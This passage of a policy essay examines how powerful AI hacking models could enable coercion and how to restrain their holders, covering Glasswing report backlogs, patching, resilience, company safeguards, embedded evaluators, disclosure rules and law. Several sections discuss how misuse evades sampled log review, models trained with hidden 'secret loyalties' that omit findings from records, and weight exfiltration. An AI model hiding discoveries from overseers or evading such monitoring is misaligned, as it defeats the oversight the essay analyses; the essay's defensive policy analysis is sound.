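Anthropic changed the programme in response. On 2 June it announced about 150 new member organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators and suppliers in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it also promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The credits pay for more AI use, but they can't cover volunteers' time off work.

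Since at least May, Anthropic had also been sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. In October it turned this into a regular service, OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects that sign up and sends them AI-written reports that no human has checked. This removes the queue at Anthropic but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Their workload depends on the quality of the reports, and the evidence on that conflicts. Professional testers examined 97 high and critical findings from an early version and judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong (Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026)). Stenberg had a worse experience with curl. In early November he said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and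 six were confirmed as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A typical project would probably find a higher proportion of real flaws in its reports, because curl had already been through so many checks.

Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched under Anthropic's Project Glasswing and that outsiders couldn't check the data (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, the programme's most persistent critic, pointed out in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By November the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 more fixes. Anthropic did not answer Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment.

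Fixes lag far behind findings, whether the right number is 217 or 629. But Garrity's data also suggest that the backlog is less dangerous than it looks. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), its 94.2 percent rate for confirmed flaws also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Busy maintainers can therefore reasonably leave some of the reported flaws unfixed.

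In November Anthropic's defensive programme had almost 33,000 suspected flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone who could fix them, because people could not check them fast enough. This backlog is the most worrying figure for coercion, since anyone who stole the list, or bought it from an employee, would have a stock of secret flaws. Many of the suspected flaws will turn out to be duplicates, trivial or imaginary, and the list would become less useful as others found the same flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

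Owners don't need to fix every vulnerability. Only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 recorded in 2026 by November had entered the American government's list of those that attackers are known to have used. Hackaday advises anyone who can't fix them all to start with that list. This works well against ordinary criminals, but the list covers only past attacks, so it can't include a flaw that a coercer is holding in reserve.

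### Writing patches without people

Automated repair is meant to shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. The best-known test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the programs so that they could score the results. In the August 2025 final, seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. DARPA put the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes and the average cost of a task at about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for such flaws.

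A volunteer project could easily afford $152, and 45 minutes is very fast compared with the two weeks it took, on average, to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. But the contest didn't cover what happens after a patch is written. Maintainers still have to check whether a patch that passes the tests has broken something the tests don't cover, and a hospital still has to install it. Automated repair also can't fix a flaw that the coercer has found and the defender hasn't.

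### Making unknown flaws less useful

Other measures work even if the defender never learns which flaws the coercer knows about. A large share of serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Writing software in *memory-safe languages* such as Rust, instead of older languages such as C, prevents most of these errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in about five years, after it started writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages.

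The main difficulty in switching to memory-safe languages is rewriting decades of old code, which AI may make easier. These languages also don't prevent every memory error. Mythos Preview found one in a program written in such a language, and Carlini and colleagues explain that this can happen because software that controls hardware directly has to switch off some of the language's checks. Nor do the languages prevent logic errors. Anthropic's ledger includes a critical flaw in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker skip the login and get an administrator's powers.

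*Formal verification* goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. It can rule out logical mistakes as well as memory errors, but it takes a lot of work. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, needed about 20 person-years to complete proofs for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. A proof is also only as reliable as the specification and the assumptions about the hardware. For now, formal verification makes most sense for small components that everything else relies on, such as the code that keeps a power station's controls separate from its other software.

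An easier step is to expose less code to strangers. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects and found nearly 500 problems. In OpenSSH, anyone on the internet could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, although the feature was off by default. After Anthropic reported its findings, the next version put about 20 percent of the code out of reach of people who had not logged in (TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*). If a coercer knew of a secret flaw in that code, they could no longer use it without logging in. Some code must stay exposed, since a login program has to read what strangers type.

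Isolation applies the same idea to whole systems by separating critical equipment from the internet and from office computers. This can prevent someone with a stolen office password from disrupting the water supply. After an attack by the Iranian group Handala in 2026, the water company Cal Water said the intruders had not breached its operational systems, according to a headline in Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026). With isolation, engineers may have to travel to equipment they used to adjust from home. The protection is also incomplete. Stuxnet reached computers that were not connected to the internet, probably on USB sticks. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, shut its pipeline as a precaution after ransomware struck its office systems.

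### Surviving an attack

Defenders can also reduce the harm a successful attack would do. This lowers H in the rule that a target should concede at most (q_r − q_c) × H, no matter how many secret flaws the coercer has. If the company in the earlier example learns to recover well enough to halve the cost of a successful attack, the most it should concede falls from $200 million to $100 million.

One way to restore service quickly is to operate equipment by hand. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, workers drove to the substations, closed the switches manually and restored power within hours. This ability weakens the threat of a long shutdown, but it requires spare staff, regular practice and equipment that can still be worked by hand, all of which look wasteful until an attack happens. Nurses can write notes on paper when a hospital's computers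 fail, but some work, such as CT scanning, has no manual substitute.

Backups weaken a threat to destroy data if the owner has practised restoring from them. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk. Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of the ones that controlled access to its network. It could restore those only because a power cut had disconnected one of them, in Ghana, before the attack. A rehearsal would have exposed the missing backups, but many organisations put rehearsals off because they take systems and staff out of normal use.

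A backup can't retrieve stolen secrets. The gang that attacked Ireland's health service in 2021 handed over the decryption key for free within a week, but kept threatening to publish patients' data. Good backups remove most of the reason to pay for a key, but they don't reduce the pressure to pay to keep stolen data private. Organizations can reduce that pressure by storing less data and encrypting the rest. A powerful hacking AI could also break in again after a hospital has restored its files, either through the same flaw or through a foothold that was copied into the backup.

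### Choosing the weakest target

A coercer can choose whom to threaten, so average repair speed matters less than the speed of the slowest organisation that somebody powerful cares about. Suppose a country has 500 hospitals, and each has a 99 percent chance of installing a patch before the deadline. On average five will miss it, and the chance that all 500 make it is below 1 percent. Someone who wants to pressure the government needs only one late hospital. A single bank with the same 99 percent chance would be a poor target, because the coercer would need that particular bank to be late.

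The organisations that most need help are often the hardest to help. OSS Scanner is meant for projects that can already keep up with their serious bug reports, so the most overloaded maintainers are poor candidates. New Glasswing members must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access. Both rules are reasonable, since an overwhelmed volunteer can't use more reports and a badly protected member might leak the model, but they mean that the strongest defenders improve first. Anthropic has since announced a programme for power and water operators (Infobae, *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software*, 2026).

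Hospitals are slow to fix their systems because they can't easily switch off a ward's computers for an update, and a medical device may need its manufacturer's approval before anyone changes its software. Utilities keep equipment for decades, sometimes after its maker has stopped supporting it. Small suppliers may have no security staff, yet an intruder who gets into one can reach its customers. Help Net Security reports that in November 2026 an attacker used a flaw at Optimizely, which helps companies test changes to their websites, to plant malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom. An organisation could have fully patched its own servers and still been affected, because the flaw was at its supplier.

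A small supplier usually has little worth extorting, so a coercer who wants a major concession would threaten the supplier's customers or the government instead. This gives governments a reason to pay for repairs at organisations that could never afford them. But patching alone is unlikely to be enough. Even if each of the 500 hospitals had a 99.9 percent chance of meeting the deadline, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one missed it. The government would also need to make the loss of one hospital bearable, with paper procedures that staff have practised and spare beds in the next city.

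## Rules and counter-threats that would restrain the holder

However fast a country repairs its systems, a coercer can probably find a hospital that hasn't fixed its own yet. Other proposals therefore aim to restrain whoever holds the hacking AI, with measures ranging from logs inside an AI company to threats against its data centres. Many of them depend on someone noticing a violation, which is difficult because a company can search for software flaws and hoard them entirely internally.

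### Rules inside an AI company

Forethought recommends that developers train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around their developer's security. It also recommends that developers use powerful hacking models to secure AI companies, governments and essential infrastructure before releasing those models widely, and that several people monitor this work.

These refusals won't stop someone who can use a version of the model without safeguards. Forethought thinks senior executives are the biggest danger because they may have access to such a version or be able to demand it. It suggests that companies log every use of these versions, require several people to approve access, or train such models only when a particular test needs one.

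Suppose one employee in 20 would go along with extortion. If the company picks two approvers at random, the chance that both would go along with it is about 1 in 400. But a chief executive who picks the approvers can look for two willing people. At least one approver should therefore answer to someone else, such as the board.

Reviewers can catch misuse without reading every log, but they are much more likely to catch someone building a stock of exploits than someone who needs only one. If they check a random 1 percent of sessions and always recognise misuse, someone who misuses the model in a single session has a 99 percent chance of going undetected, while someone who needs 300 sessions has about a 5 percent chance.

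Misuse is hard to recognise because, as Forethought notes, defenders also have to find flaws before they can fix them. A session run by someone who plans to keep a flaw secret may look just like a defender's until that person fails to report it. Reviewers would therefore have to compare the flaws the model found with those the company reported to software makers.

An executive could also secretly train a model to serve him, and that model might omit its best discoveries from the official records. Forethought wants outside auditors to check for these "secret loyalties". It cites a 2025 experiment in which auditors looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. A team that could only question the model failed to find the goal, while teams that could examine its training data succeeded.

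Companies also have to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They can limit how fast data leaves the computers that store the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte an hour, copying them takes about 83 days, which gives guards time to notice the theft. But a list of software flaws might take up only a few megabytes, so it needs separate protection.

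Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, because some people would misuse the AI only if they had an easy opportunity. Removing a safeguard may also alert colleagues. But company rules bind only the company's staff, so a thief who has copied the weights or a government with its own model can ignore them.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

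Outsiders have more reason to trust a company's records if someone independent can read them. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses dangers from models a company is already using internally. While using a model internally, a company could also build up a secret stock of software flaws.

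In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can object publicly, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. METR generally can't see customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers or the design of the models.

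Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. METR is there by invitation, so Anthropic could end the arrangement, while a bank can't send its examiners away. If Anthropic did end it, the public would probably find out, and anyone relying on the company's promises would have reason to worry.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for access, reporting or funding. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in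 which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it still has a reason to keep its client happy.

In November, OpenAI announced a more limited pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics said it fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI can often decide who is on the assessment teams and which employees they may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that they lacked the promised access. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it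 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

The OpenAI assessments also test for a different problem. Apollo will check whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A model that faithfully helped an executive prepare an extortion campaign could pass both. METR has a better chance of noticing such a campaign at Anthropic, because it can also assess incidents and the company's safety practices.

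Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious.

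### Deadlines for reporting flaws

A simple rule against hoarding would require anyone whose AI finds a flaw to report it to the software's maker within, say, a week. At the loss rate used earlier, an owner with no rivals whose AI finds 1,000 flaws a year could eventually accumulate about 6,900. If the owner reported each flaw after seven days, the stock of unreported flaws would be only about 19.

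However, the owner could still use a reported flaw until the fix was in place. If fixes took another 60 days, the owner would have about 180 usable flaws. Reporting deadlines therefore work best when fixes are fast, but many of the open-source projects that Anthropic has sent reports to are far behind on fixing flaws.

The usual 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw puts pressure on software makers who would otherwise ignore it. But if a volunteer maintainer can't fix the flaw within 90 days, a strict deadline forces the finder to publish it while people are still exposed, which is what a coercer might threaten to do. A better rule would require finders to report flaws to the maker quickly but allow more time before publication when the maker is working on a fix.

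The holder can easily break either rule in secret, since nobody else knows when it found a flaw. An inspector could plant flaws in a test program, have the company scan it, and check that the company reports every flaw the model found. This would catch a careless company, but a careful one might recognise the test. Thieves and hostile states would ignore the rules.

Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning about them. This may speed up repairs, but it also gives the state early knowledge of flaws it could exploit. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting, so it doesn't cover a flaw that a coercer has found but not yet used.

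### When a government may keep a flaw

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether an agency that discovers a software flaw should disclose it or keep it for spying, law enforcement or military use. The White House published the current rules in 2017. Representatives of several departments consider how widely people use the software, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and how valuable it is to the government. The rules favour disclosure in most cases. If the government keeps a flaw, officials must reconsider the decision every year.

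A similar board could decide whether an AI company may keep a flaw secret, for example while it waits for a safe way to fix a power station. The board would need members who represent the people at risk, because a board of intelligence officials might be too willing to keep flaws for their own use.

Agreements with foreign partners or commercial suppliers can exempt a flaw from the American review process. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside group to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone but said it had not bought the technical details, so it had nothing to submit for review. The process is a policy rather than a law, so a president could change it. Outsiders can't check most decisions. An unclassified report gave the number of flaws the government disclosed in 2023, which was 39, but not the number it kept.

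Officials who handle a few dozen flaws a year can't debate each of the thousands that AI could find, so they would need to disclose most of them automatically. An agency could also avoid the process by not looking for a flaw until it needs one. If its AI can find a way into a particular system overnight, the agency has the same power as one that stockpiles flaws, but it has no stockpile for officials to review. To cover such cases, officials would have to review how agencies use the model as well as which flaws they keep.

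### What the law requires

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. The order also creates a clearinghouse, run with volunteers from industry, to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches.

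All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The review is also tied to a planned release, so it would not cover a company that kept its best hacking model to itself, even though that company would be the most worrying holder.

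Ropes & Gray suggests in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel they must follow the voluntary terms. That seems plausible, since only ten days later the government used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models.

The order does less to restrain the government. The NSA, which breaks into foreign computers, may get to examine a new model before most defenders do. The order calls for limits on how the government uses these models, but leaves the details to be worked out with developers. The clearinghouse could collect many unpatched flaws, and the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating such sensitive data in one place would attract hackers.

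Existing criminal law is stricter. In the United States it is a crime to demand money or another "thing of value" by threatening to damage someone's computer, and the executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI for illegal hacking. Political demands are harder to fit into extortion law. In England, blackmail requires an intention to gain money or property, or to make someone else lose it. A company that demanded an exemption worth billions would probably meet that test, but a faction that demanded a minister's resignation might not. British terrorism law could cover the faction, since it includes threats to seriously disrupt electronic systems to influence the government for a political cause.

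Criminal law relies on victims to come forward, and a company that has secretly paid to avoid embarrassment may not want to. Courts also have little power over foreign states, and American computer-crime law exempts authorised work by the country's intelligence agencies. A court cannot imprison an AI system that acts on its own, though it might punish the people who released it. Competition law sometimes forces a dominant company to supply a customer, which could help someone who was refused a defensive AI, but such cases can take years.

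The EU has the broadest powers over AI developers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. Ordering a model off the market would also do little to deter a company that was already threatening to withhold it from Europeans.

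California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But none of these laws requires an AI company to report every flaw its models find in other people's software, get an outsider's approval before an internal search for flaws, or offer defensive AI to everyone on equal terms.

### Sabotage by rival states

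Another state might restrain a holder that the law can't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a country trying to gain a monopoly on the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would fear that the country might lose control of its AI, and also that it might succeed and dictate terms to everyone else.

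The rival could begin by spying on the project and then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first by hacking and then with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think no country could protect its data centres well enough to escape this threat. Building them underground could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage them during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat already exists, but they want states to make it safer by agreeing in advance on which actions would provoke which responses, allowing inspections and building data centres away from cities.

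Nuclear deterrence relies on each side knowing roughly what the other has and what would trigger a response. AI projects are harder to judge from outside. A country might miss a breakthrough that came from better software rather than a bigger data centre, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Sabotage may also fail. If a rival has a 70 percent chance of noticing a dangerous project in time and a 70 percent chance of then disabling it, the project still survives about half the time. Bombing another state's data centre could start a war, so a threat to do it may not be believable.

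The threat also works poorly against a holder that already has a hacking AI. Sabotage can delay training, but a finished model needs far fewer computers to run, and its owner can keep copies in several places. Someone who steals a copy doesn't need a large data centre. A holder that is far ahead in hacking can also protect its own systems better, which leaves its rivals with fewer options short of missiles.

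Preparing for sabotage also conflicts with getting flaws fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a zero-day in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. A government that wanted to keep this option would have to leave the flaw unfixed, exposing everyone else who used the product.

Still, the fear of sabotage might discourage a government from openly seeking a monopoly, since rivals would have time to notice. It does much less to restrain a company that already has a lead and keeps quiet about it.

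### Refusing together

Targets can also make coercion less profitable by agreeing not to give in. In 2023, dozens of countries in the International Counter Ransomware Initiative declared that their governments should not pay ransoms. The declaration didn't cover private companies, and it would be hard to extend to a hospital whose patients might die if it refused to pay. Refusing helps everyone by discouraging the next attack, but the victim suffers the consequences.

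A shared fund could make refusal easier. In the earlier example, refusing costs the company $300 million on average, and complying costs $100 million plus the concession. If the fund covers 60 percent of the loss, but only for members that refuse, refusing costs the company $120 million. The most it should concede falls from $200 million to $20 million.

Such a fund works only if members can't secretly give in and still claim the money. When Italy began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families in 1991 to stop them paying ransoms, some families hid kidnappings from the police. It also can't bring back a dead patient or make stolen medical records private again. A coercer could look for victims outside the group, so the richest members would have to consider covering poorer countries too.

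Governments could add a promise to investigate together and punish the coercer, whichever member it threatened. This would work best against a company, which has assets and customers in many countries. A large state could retaliate against the group, and some members might then decide that the fund wasn't worth the retaliation.

### Agreed limits on attacks

In July 2015, a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on a voluntary rule that states should not use hacking to intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure. Five months later, hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid. American prosecutors have since charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

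A stronger agreement could ban threats as well as attacks, and forbid states from planting footholds like Volt Typhoon's in hospitals, power grids and water systems. A foothold is harder to notice than a blackout and may go undetected for years, and its owner can claim that it was only there to spy. Even after a blackout, investigators may take months to prove who caused it.

States may still have a reason to accept limits. If AI makes it easy to disable power grids and hospitals, a country that attacks its rival's may soon lose its own. An agreement between states wouldn't directly bind a company or a criminal group, so governments would have to promise to stop attacks launched from their territory, and some already tolerate ransomware gangs.

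### Sharing access without arming attackers

Many of these measures would be less necessary if no one had a monopoly on the best hacking AI. Forethought therefore wants developers to share their AI's capabilities as widely as they safely can. It accepts that some capabilities are too dangerous for the public, but wants several independent groups to have access even to those.

Sharing the AI makes a coercer's promise of safety less valuable and lets others fix the flaws the coercer planned to use. The table compares these effects for the company in the earlier example, using invented figures. Each of ten vetted organisations has a 1 percent chance of misusing or leaking the AI in a way that leads to an attack on the company. Fixing half the flaws halves the holder's chance of a successful attack. If everyone gets access, there is a 60 percent chance that somebody else attacks the company even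 after those repairs.

| Who gets the AI | Most the company should concede | Chance of harm if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The holder alone | $200 million | 30% |
| Ten organisations, which fix nothing | $181 million | 37% |
| Ten organisations, which fix half the flaws | $90 million | 23% |
| Everyone, and owners fix half the flaws | $40 million | 66% |

Giving the AI to everyone weakens the coercer most but leaves the company in the greatest danger. Limiting it to ten organisations that fix flaws reduces both the coercer's leverage and the company's risk. As with the earlier dispute over releasing Mythos Preview, the answer would change if criminals already had an equally capable AI.

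A holder that shares the model with defenders still has a monopoly if it can switch off their access. To prevent that, someone else has to hold a copy, and each copy gives thieves another target. A few well-guarded copies, held by governments or companies that don't answer to each other, would probably remove much of the holder's power to withhold defence and carry far less risk than a public release. The custodians would need the same logs and outside inspectors as the original developer, since any of them could also use the model for coercion.
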